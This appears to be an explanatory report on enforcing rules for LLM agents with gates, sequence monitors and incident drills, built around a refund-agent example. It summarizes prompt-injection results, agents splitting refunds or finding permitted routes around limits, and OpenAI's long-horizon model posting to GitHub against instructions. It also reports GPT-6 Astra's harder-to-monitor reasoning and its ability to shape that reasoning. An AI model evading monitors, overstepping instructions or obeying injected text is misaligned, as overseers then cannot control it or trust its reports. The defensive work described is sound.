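*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a case of this kind, in which a customer gives an airline's agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a gate that read the booking database handled the case correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. A rule in a gate also stays in force when a conversation gets too long and is compacted. Compaction could not have removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval if the instruction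 had been a rule in a gate.

A gate needs to handle missing facts as carefully as false ones. Suppose an order's fraud field is blank. If a program treats the blank as "no", the rule forbidding the refund won't apply, and the program will allow the refund. Sankar and colleagues' gate counts a missing fact as an error and denies the call. Reddy and colleagues chose to let the call go ahead when the error is in the gate itself, such as a crash.

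### When the facts change after the check

A decision can be correct when the gate makes it but wrong by the time the tool runs. Suppose a customer has already received €600 today and has two chats open, each with an approved refund of €300 waiting. The shop's daily limit is €1,000. If the gate checks both calls before either payment goes out, it calculates a total of €900 each time and allows both. The two payments then bring the customer's total for the day to €1,200.

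Sankar and colleagues prevent this with a "dispatch reservation", which the gate records before the tool runs. The first refund reserves €300, so the second check starts from €900. The second refund would bring the total to €1,200, so the gate denies the call. The check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step, or both chats could still pass the check before either refund is reserved. If the payment system then times out, the shop doesn't know whether the money went out. The gate keeps the reservation and doesn't retry automatically, since a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

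Approvals can go out of date too. Sankar's group ties each approval to the exact action, its arguments and a "revision", a short code calculated from the records the decision depends on. If a manager approves the €900 and the order then changes, so does the code, and the approval no longer counts. Each approval also works only once.

This strictness can inconvenience customers. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking again, and the gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm once more, but it transferred her to a person instead.

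### Languages for stating rules

AgentSpec, an early system for agents, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could run before issue_refund, check whether the amount exceeds €200 and no approval exists, and if so ask a person. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that AgentSpec's conditions can't refer to the state behind the tools, such as who owns an order.

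Their own system, Agent-C, can use both that state and the order of earlier calls. One of its rules lets an agent open an order only if an earlier call identified the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and checks each call while the model is still writing it, using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold. With an open model, Agent-C can back up and have the model rewrite a single argument. A company that rents its model has to request the whole call again, because providers don't expose the probabilities needed to rewrite just one argument.

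Rego and Cedar come from ordinary access control, where companies use them to decide matters such as which employee may open which file. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, and Amazon developed Cedar. In Cedar, the €200 rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 || context.approved };
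```

Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Neither language keeps a history of what an agent has done, so the application would have to supply the running total for the daily limit. Rules in a simple language are also easier to analyze. Yu and colleagues describe a system that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar and uses Cedar's analyzer to find rules that conflict or have no effect. Ray proved that no program can do this reliably for more powerful languages.

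Sankar's group wrote its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Rules can use three operators that refer to the past: something was true at the previous relevant event, it happened at least once, or it has remained true since an earlier event. For example, the shop could require that the agent has looked up this order at least once. The researchers proved that their program applies the rules exactly as the language's formal definition requires, for every possible history. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the check adds no work to each call. Like Ray's certificates, the proof doesn't show that a rule is right.

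### Compiling rules from a written policy

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary prose, and rewriting them as code takes time. NOMOS uses a language model to translate them before the agent is deployed. The model can only match each sentence of the policy with a condition from a fixed list prepared by a person, such as "the user has not confirmed", and name the tools it applies to. NOMOS repeats this five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produce.

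Yu and colleagues found that such rules often can't work as written. One policy told agents to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A similar rule in the shop would block look_up_order until the agent had looked up the order.

NOMOS finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, without calling a model again. It repaired or rejected 37% of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of 53 for a retailer. In a separate trial with these checks and the vote switched off, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the retailer's 5 could not work.

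Some faults make a gate too permissive. In one set of rules for an office agent, a rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients". The rule therefore had nothing to check and never blocked an email. In one test on a workplace chat system, a similar mismatch let through all 15 of the attacks that succeeded.

A rule can also pass these checks and still misstate the policy. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded runs. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The shop could likewise test a rule from version 9 against last month's refunds before switching it on, keeping in mind that some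 of those refunds were wrong.

### Labels that follow data through a run

Some rules depend on where information came from. The shop may want to ensure that one customer's address never reaches another customer, but a gate that checks only the proposed email can't always determine whose address it contains. To track this, software attaches a data label with the customer's identity to each order the agent reads. Anything derived from the order inherits the label, and the gate compares the labels with the recipient before send_email runs. A summary of two customers' orders carries both labels, so the gate would block the agent from sending it to either customer.

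It is hard to decide what counts as "derived". A language model mixes everything in its input, so the cautious choice is to give everything it writes every label found in that input. After a few steps, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. CaMeL, a defense against injected instructions, reduces this problem by separating the trusted plan from the untrusted data and tracking where each piece of data may go. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL stopped all attacks on some models but lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

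Labels for privacy or trust wouldn't have stopped the €900 refund. The agent didn't send anyone else's data, and version 7 came from the shop's own documents, so it would have carried a trusted label. The shop would have needed a label marking version 7 as superseded.

### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

Pro2Guard tries to intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden call. It learns from recorded runs how often one kind of state leads to another, and uses those rates to estimate the chance that the current run will end in a violation. With invented figures, suppose that after a search returns version 7, the agent proposes a refund above €200 in 30% of runs, and that 80% of those proposals lack approval. The estimated risk is 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. If the shop's threshold is 10%, Pro2Guard pauses the run after the search.

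About three-quarters of those pauses would be unnecessary, and an exact check on issue_refund would stop the payment anyway. Prediction is more useful when the last step is hard to judge, or when stopping late causes problems, for example if the agent has already promised the customer a refund. The estimate also depends on old runs, so it may be wrong after the model or policy changes.

AgentTrust takes a simpler approach to the same problem by looking for seven known sequences of actions. Reading a file of passwords, encoding its contents and sending data to a website can each be harmless, but all three in a row suggest theft.

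### Experiments with customer-service agents

Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a retailer, an airline and a phone company under written policies. They ran five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. The agents had either no gate, a gate that reported only that a call had not run, or a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

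| Setup | Forbidden calls executed | Tasks completed | Runs a judge flagged | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | At least 33 | 72.7% | 9.7% | n/a |
| Gate, bare denial | 0 | 68.9% | 5.6% | 983 |
| Gate with feedback | 0 | 70.9% | 6.5% | 719 |

The 33 forbidden calls changed records in 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%. The two gates blocked far more than 33 calls, partly because agents repeated calls and many of the blocked calls were to tools the agent didn't have.

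The zero violation counts show that the gate worked as designed, but the same rules both defined the violations and blocked them. The judge's figures are more independent because it compared the agents' actions with the original written policy. However, the judge was the largest of the five language models tested, and it sometimes ignored evidence that the gate had used.

Agents that received feedback went on to meet the missing requirement and complete the action in 9.1% of denied cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Task completion fell significantly with a bare denial but not with feedback. The effect of the gate with feedback varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest model.

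Reddy and colleagues found that gates can make agents more successful. They used the airline part of the same benchmark, where a tool cancels a non-refundable booking if the request is correctly formatted. They call the result a "silent wrong state", because the booking is gone, no error appears and the agent reports success. These made up 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, an older low-cost model from OpenAI.

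The researchers added four gates, which checked cancellations, baggage charges, the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. When they repeated the test with 15 new attempts per task, the gain in successful runs was almost the same. On the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test.

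The gates differed greatly in quality. The researchers counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the call. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but its exact contribution is unclear because removing it in a test with five gates lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success.

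Kamath's group tested Agent-C on the earlier version of this benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. In one test, a customer who had paid by card demanded a refund to PayPal. Without a gate, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, even though its instructions forbade this.

### Speed and accuracy on computer commands

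AgentTrust checks actions such as deleting files, running commands and sending data over a network. It first undoes simple disguises, such as a command that stores "rm", the instruction to delete, under another name. It then applies 170 rules and answers allow, warn, block or review. Yang compared it with other methods on 300 invented actions:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions missed | Median time |
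|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| Rules, then DeepSeek-V3 unless blocked | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The rules alone gave the most correct verdicts, but adding the language model cut the share of missed dangers by a factor of about seven. That could be worth the extra false alarms for an agent that can delete a company's data, but probably not for one that answers routine questions.

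Yang wrote both the rules and the test cases, so the 95% is a generous estimate. A second test used 630 new cases, but Yang added rules after seeing which cases AgentTrust missed. The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for that test, 96.7% and 95.4%. Neither figure measures how well AgentTrust would handle attacks that Yang had not seen.

The time a gate adds depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. NOMOS doesn't call one and takes about 3 microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues had a language model read the conversation and check each change, airline runs took 74% longer, with no significant difference in task success.

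### Do gates make agents less useful?

A common objection to strict gates is that they make agents safe mainly by limiting how much they get done. The strongest evidence for this is a study summarized in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026). The study's gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding comes from one study.

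Yu's group measured the same combination of safety and success and got a better result. On airline tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking any of a separate, hand-written set of rules rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. The agent made a third as many booking changes as before, but most of the changes it no longer made had been violations. On retail tasks, the share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, though that gain almost disappears if one "yes" from the customer counts as approval for several changes that the agent announced together.

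The cost was much higher in some other settings. Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on the four parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray used:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
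| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The difference comes largely from one rule, which lets the agent act only on people, addresses and links that the user has named. A bank customer usually says whom to pay. In a workplace chat, someone may ask the agent to summarize the article a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link it found in the chat. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

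Sankar and colleagues saw a similar pattern on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Their gate let agents read records but authorized no changes, and ordinary task completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

The shop's €200 rule should therefore add little overhead. It affects only large refunds, and the facts it needs are already in the shop's records. The main drawbacks are the time people spend approving those refunds and the wait for customers with valid claims.

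A separate gate may be unnecessary if the tool itself enforces the rule. Reddy and colleagues added gates to retail tools that already rejected most forbidden calls, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the drop could be due to chance. One gate also had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. If the shop wrote issue_refund itself, it could put the €200 check inside the tool, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

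### Wrong rules and harm through permitted calls

A gate enforces a rule just as reliably when the rule is wrong. The airline policy in Yu's tests forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the passenger to move to a better cabin. Both changes use the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked both. The researchers' hand-written rules for detecting violations contained the same error, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. The researchers found it when a language model reviewed the refusals and they checked the disputed ones against the records.

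Rules can also be missing. On the retail tasks, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them broke two parts of the policy that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of those parts covered where refunds may go.

Even a complete set of rules can permit harmful actions. In the banking tests, the gate allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. No money reached the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent obeyed an injected instruction by paying someone the customer had paid before. With a different model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 attacks and paid out $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000, made during a task in which the customer had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker might get into the transaction history by first sending the customer a small payment.

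The shop's rule has a similar gap. An agent that may not refund €900 at once could issue four refunds of €200 and one of €100. Each is within the limit, and together they stay under the daily cap of €1,000. A denial that states the €200 limit might prompt the agent to try this. The shop can close the gap by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. The second €200 refund would then need approval because it would bring the total to €400.

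Some harm involves no tool call for the gate to check, such as wrongly telling a customer she has no right to a refund. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that aimed to make the agent say something harmful still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

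## Reviewing alerts and stopping a running agent

Even if the shop limits the total refunded on each order, its agent could pay out €900 by refunding €180 on each of five orders. Every call would pass the gate, because no order's refund exceeds €200 and the customer's total stays under €1,000 for the day. Someone reading the whole run would notice that the customer had complained about only one order, and that the agent turned to the other four after the gate blocked a €900 refund.

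The shop could add a rule against this, but it can't predict every harmful combination of permitted steps. A sequence monitor assesses, during the run, what the actions so far are likely to lead to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) puts the question as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

### How a sequence monitor works

In a simple version, a language model receives the customer's request, the shop's rules and all the steps so far, and returns a verdict. Depending on the verdict, the application lets the run continue, alerts a person or pauses the run.

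Rereading the whole run so far after each step takes a lot of computation. In a run of 100 steps, the monitor would read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps in total. If it checked only after every tenth step, it would read 550, but the agent could take up to nine more steps after a violation before the next check.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses a cascade to reduce the computation needed for monitoring. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence. Even with the cascade, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers.

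The monitor also needs a way to link requests from the same run. OpenAI offers such a monitor to companies that build on its models. According to its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically if the application uses one of three mechanisms that link its requests. Without one of these, the shop can receive alerts, but nothing stops the agent. The older Chat Completions interface has no such monitoring, so the shop should check which interface its agent uses before relying on this protection.

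### Waiting for the verdict or letting the agent continue

An application can pause the agent until the monitor returns a result, or let it continue. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs 15 minutes to review an alert. If the agent continues, it can take 150 actions before the reviewer decides. Pausing it prevents damage during the review but makes a customer with a valid request wait 15 minutes.

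Even a fast monitor can be too slow for a short run. At ten actions a minute, the refund agent makes a tool call every six seconds, so it searches the policy at 12 seconds, pays at 18 and sends the email at 24. Suppose the monitor has a copy of version 9 and takes 15 seconds to notice that the search returned the wrong document. Its verdict arrives at 27 seconds, after the agent has paid the refund and sent the email. If the application held issue_refund until the verdict, the customer would wait nine seconds longer and the shop would keep its €900.

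OpenAI's monitor doesn't make the agent wait for its checks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its current flagship model, acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The developer guide tells companies to keep human approval for consequential actions. By contrast, *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes safeguards in Anthropic's coding agent that check actions before they run, replacing a person's approval of each one.

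The shop could let its agent look up orders and search policies freely but require approval before it makes payments or sends emails. Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, recommends a similar division in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He says agents are nearly useless during incidents if every action on live systems needs approval, and he would require it only for actions that are irreversible or could affect a lot at once.

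### How many reviewers the alerts need

If a monitor raises 300 alerts a day and each takes six minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 30 hours. That requires five reviewers if each can spend six hours a day on alerts. At the 8.7% precision in the earlier classifier example, only about 26 of the 300 alerts would be true positives.

Five reviewers are enough only if alerts can wait for office hours. If 300 alerts arrive evenly over a day, that is 12.5 an hour, and one reviewer can handle ten. A single reviewer on an eight-hour night shift would end with 20 alerts unreviewed, or two hours of work. An agent that triggered a new alert at that point could take 1,200 actions before anyone reviewed the alert. Two reviewers on duty at all times would keep up on average, but that takes 48 hours of staff time a day, or eight people working six-hour shifts.

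Computer security analysts have struggled for years to keep up with alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen write that these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centers experience burnout, though the figure doesn't show how much of it comes from alerts. Reviewing an agent's work may be harder still, because the reviewer has to know the subject. For example, someone who checks whether an agent treated a bank's new client fairly needs to understand compliance rules and discrimination.

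The shop can reduce the workload by grouping alerts from the same run and sending people alerts about payments before alerts about tone.

### Approving by habit

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve.

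A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports the following results from Anthropic's comparison of human testers with its automatic classifier:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't explain why the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on. Perhaps many of them couldn't tell what a command would do.

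Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default for many users. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This may be because plans leave more room for disagreement than commands, but the figure suggests that people do use judgment when the question is broad and easy to understand.

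Refunds are easier to understand than computer commands, so the shop's manager would probably do better than the testers. But if she blocked only 5% of improper refunds, 19 out of 20 would still get through under version 9's approval rule. The approval screen should show her the amount, the customer's reason and the current policy, because "Allow issue_refund?" doesn't give her enough information to decide. The shop can also show her fewer routine requests and occasionally include a refund she should reject.

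### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model it had built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model tried to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

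OpenAI says that it "quickly" closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries credit the submission.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents. It says the limited, monitored deployment let it identify the problems, but the account doesn't specify whether a monitor, an employee or another participant first noticed the GitHub post, or how long that took.

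Before restoring access, OpenAI built tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which it had found to be a weakness. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause a session. When it does, the user sees an alert, examines what the agent did and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published its account and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. It was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

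To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, though OpenAI gives no figures, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The result is probably optimistic, because incidents like the replayed ones had prompted the new safeguards.

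### Meta's internal agent

In March 2026, an AI agent inside Meta answered a technical question on an internal forum. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* summarizes press reports that the agent posted inaccurate advice without approval and that an employee followed it. Sensitive company and user data was then accessible for nearly two hours to employees who had no right to see it.

ComplexDiscovery reports that incident responders contained the exposure and that Meta classed it as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The summaries by the AI Incident Database and the OECD, in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), give the exposure's duration but not what first revealed it.

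According to the database, a person made the change that exposed the data. If so, the agent's trace might contain only a forum post, and pausing the agent afterwards would not have cut off access to the data. Checking the post before it appeared could have prevented the incident, if the reviewer had recognized the bad advice. Meta would have needed to monitor its data permissions as well as its agent to detect the exposure.

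### Monitoring the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A monitor can read this text alongside the actions. In the refund run, the log of actions shows a payment of €900. The reasoning might include "the policy allows up to €1,000", which points to an honest mistake caused by version 7. If it included "this needs approval, but the customer is upset", that would suggest the model recognized the approval rule and made the payment anyway.

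OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. According to the Astra system card, though, highly destructive actions are usually incriminating by themselves. Reasoning matters more when a bad action looks like an honest error, such as when a model deliberately does poor work on a task it could do well.

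A company that rents a model from a provider often can't see the model's full reasoning and has to rely on the provider's monitor. OpenAI's alerts give at most a general category of concern, and sometimes no reason.

#### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the model can reach a result through computation it never writes down and then produce a plausible explanation.

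Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing its input, for example by adding a hint. If the answers shift towards the hint, it had an effect, and a monitor should be able to find it in the reasoning. In some of OpenAI's tests, including a set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained an "independent-looking rationale", in the system card's words. A monitor that read only this reasoning would have had difficulty detecting the real influence.

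The shop faces the same uncertainty when its agent's reasoning cites version 7, and replays with version 9 would help to settle it.

#### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it stated in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card compares three monitors, each with access to a different part of the record.

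| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Most of the difference disappeared when its reasoning was long. The improvement in the second row is partly real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but OpenAI attributes some of it to flaws in the tests.

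OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.

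OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The shorter reasoning, however, also appeared in tests without that instruction. The company also says that Astra generally respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. This supports the company's claim, but a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags for the same behavior. That effect is probably small here, because the category covers conspicuous acts such as deleting data without permission.

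The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as "deeply worried" by the trend. The shop should therefore treat an agent's reasoning as a useful lead but base its controls on the agent's actions. For example, a €900 refund without approval breaks version 9 however convincing the agent's explanation is.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

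Once a reviewer confirms a violation, the shop has five things to do.

**Pausing the run** means that the application stops sending the agent's tool calls. OpenAI's guide warns companies not to retry a stopped workflow automatically, as many programs do after any error. It also warns that an alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the shop has to check its own records to confirm that the agent stopped. A pause can leave work half done. If it falls between the payment and the email, the customer receives money without an explanation.

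A program that the agent started may keep running after the model stops. Revoking the program's passwords and access keys blocks it from the systems they protect. But if every run of a shop's refund agent shares one payment password, revoking it stops refunds for all customers. Giving each run its own short-lived credentials lets the shop shut out one run without stopping the others.

To preserve the trace, the shop saves the spans, messages, request identifiers and the document that the search returned, and suspends any automatic deletion. It should do this before anyone repairs the index, because removing version 7 could destroy the best evidence of the cause.

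**Reverse what it can.** For the refund run, the options are limited:

| Result of the run | Reversible? | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| €900 payment | Sometimes | Cancel it if the provider hasn't sent it yet; otherwise ask for the money back |
| Confirmation email | No | Send a correction |
| Version 7 in the index | Yes | Remove it after saving a copy |

The shop shouldn't try to recover the money automatically. Version 9 allows a €900 refund with approval, so a manager first has to decide what the customer was owed. If the manager would have approved the full amount, the customer can keep it. If the customer was owed only €300, the shop asks for €600 back. The shop can't unsend the email, and the customer may already have spent the money because of it, so a quick correction reduces the harm but doesn't fully undo it.

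**Notifying those affected.** The customer needs to be told clearly what happened and what she has to do. The payment provider may need to cancel the transfer, and whoever maintains the policy index needs to know that version 7 is still in it. Some incidents also have to be reported to the authorities.

An organization can decide in advance much of how it will respond to an alert. For example, a reviewer on a night shift should know whether she may pause the agent without asking anyone. At OpenAI, the highest-priority monitoring alerts go straight to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

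### Drills

Serious alarms may be too rare for staff to learn from them. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, and only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered it. A company with so few real cases has to plant violations for its staff to practice on.

The shop could set up a test customer and a dummy payment tool, have the agent read version 7 and let it "refund" €900. The reviewers wouldn't know that it was a drill, but someone in charge would, so that nobody contacts a real customer or shuts down the whole service. With invented times and an agent that takes ten actions a minute, the record might look like this:

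| Event | Time | Actions since the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €900 without approval | 10:00 | 0 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 10:04 | 40 |
| A reviewer opens the alert | 10:19 | 190 |
| The reviewer decides to stop the run | 10:25 | 250 |
| The agent's tool calls stop | 10:27 | 270 |
| The agent's credentials stop working | 10:33 | n/a |

The alert spent 15 of the first 27 minutes in a queue. Doubling the monitor's speed would save only two minutes, while opening the alert at once would save 15. The shop could also pause runs automatically when an alert is raised, which would stop this one after about 40 actions. But if 274 of its 300 daily alerts are false and each pause lasts 21 minutes, customers with acceptable requests would wait a total of about 96 hours a day. Automatic pauses therefore make the most sense for the few alerts that involve large payments or other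 serious harm.

Response time should be measured from the moment of the violation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning, and then allows the teams up to 30 minutes to rule out a real violation. Together these targets allow an hour, enough for 600 actions at the same pace, and they don't include the time before the system detects the problem.

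A drill should also confirm that each step worked. After revoking the credentials, the shop can check that a harmless call with them fails. It can also compare the saved trace with what the test agent actually did, and check that the draft correction to the customer is accurate. Repeating the drill at night or late in a shift would show whether reviewers become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did.

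## Where observability ends and governance begins

A drill can show how quickly the shop stops a wrong refund, but it can't settle whether €200 is the right limit, which is a question of governance. The shop can learn from a good trace that its agent paid €900 because the search returned version 7, but not who chose the €200 limit, who may waive it, how many breaches are acceptable or who should bear the loss.

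Enforcement lies between observability and governance. A gate applies the €200 rule to every call in the same way, whether the shop chose the figure after studying a year of claims or copied it from a competitor.

### Questions that a trace leaves open

If one run in 10,000 breached the approval rule, the shop's 1,000 runs a day would produce about 36 breaches a year, costing about €33,000 at €900 each. Having a second person check 100 refunds a day would cost about €91,000 a year, at five minutes each and €30 an hour, so the shop would lose money on the check even if it caught every breach.

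The shop can measure the breach rate from traces, but someone has to decide whether to accept it. The calculation also counts only the shop's money. If the same error rate meant that 36 customers a year wrongly lost a refund, the shop would be saving money at their expense, and someone with the authority would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

Responsibility for a loss can be hard to settle. *Governance Is What Lets Enterprises Move Faster on AI*, an article by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring and control software, gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a bank's customer-service agent. It lists five candidates for blame: the attacker, the business unit that put the agent in front of customers, the agent's supplier, the model's developer and the tools the agent called. Fiddler's working answer is that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, but the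 company concedes that lawyers, regulators and business owners disagree.

The shop paid the €900, so it bears the loss at first. If an outside firm maintains the policy index, the shop might recover some of the money from that firm. The trace can show that the index returned version 7, but the shop would have to check the contract to see whether the firm had promised to keep the index current.

### Four combinations

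A company can have observability, enforcement or governance without the other two, and each gap tends to produce its own kind of failure.

| Combination | What the shop has | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Watched but ungoverned | Full traces and alerts, but nobody in charge of the refund rules | Staff see the same breach every week, and nobody has the authority to stop it |
| Governed on paper but unwatched | An approved policy with a named owner, but no measurements | The owner believes the limit is €200 while the agent pays €900 |
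| Enforced without records | A gate that blocks calls but keeps no log | Nobody can find out which customers the gate wrongly refused |
| All three joined | An owner, a gate and a log of its decisions | The rule may still be wrong, but the owner has the evidence to correct it |

OpenAI had a mild form of the first problem when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because its testers had concerns, but no rule let those concerns block the release.

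Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers are an example of the second. The company had a policy, but the classifiers were off on some platforms for almost a year without triggering an alert. Many executives seem to suspect similar gaps in their own companies. Fiddler cites a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which roughly 78% of respondents lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The survey measured confidence, so it doesn't show how many would fail.

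In the third combination, the gate stops forbidden calls, which can make the system look safe, but some of those calls may be ones it should have allowed. Yu's group caught the phone company's reversed rule on overdue bills by replaying recorded runs. Without records, a company would have to wait for customers to complain before it found such an error.

### What a governed control needs

To govern the €200 limit, the shop needs five things.

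| Element | For the €200 limit |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager who may change the limit and answers for its effects |
| Versioned rule | Version 9 with its start date, linked to the code that the gate runs |
| Measured threshold | The number of unapproved refunds at which someone must act |
| Exception process | Who may waive the limit, for which cases and for how long |
| Evidence | The gate's decisions, the approvals and a regular comparison with the payment provider's file |

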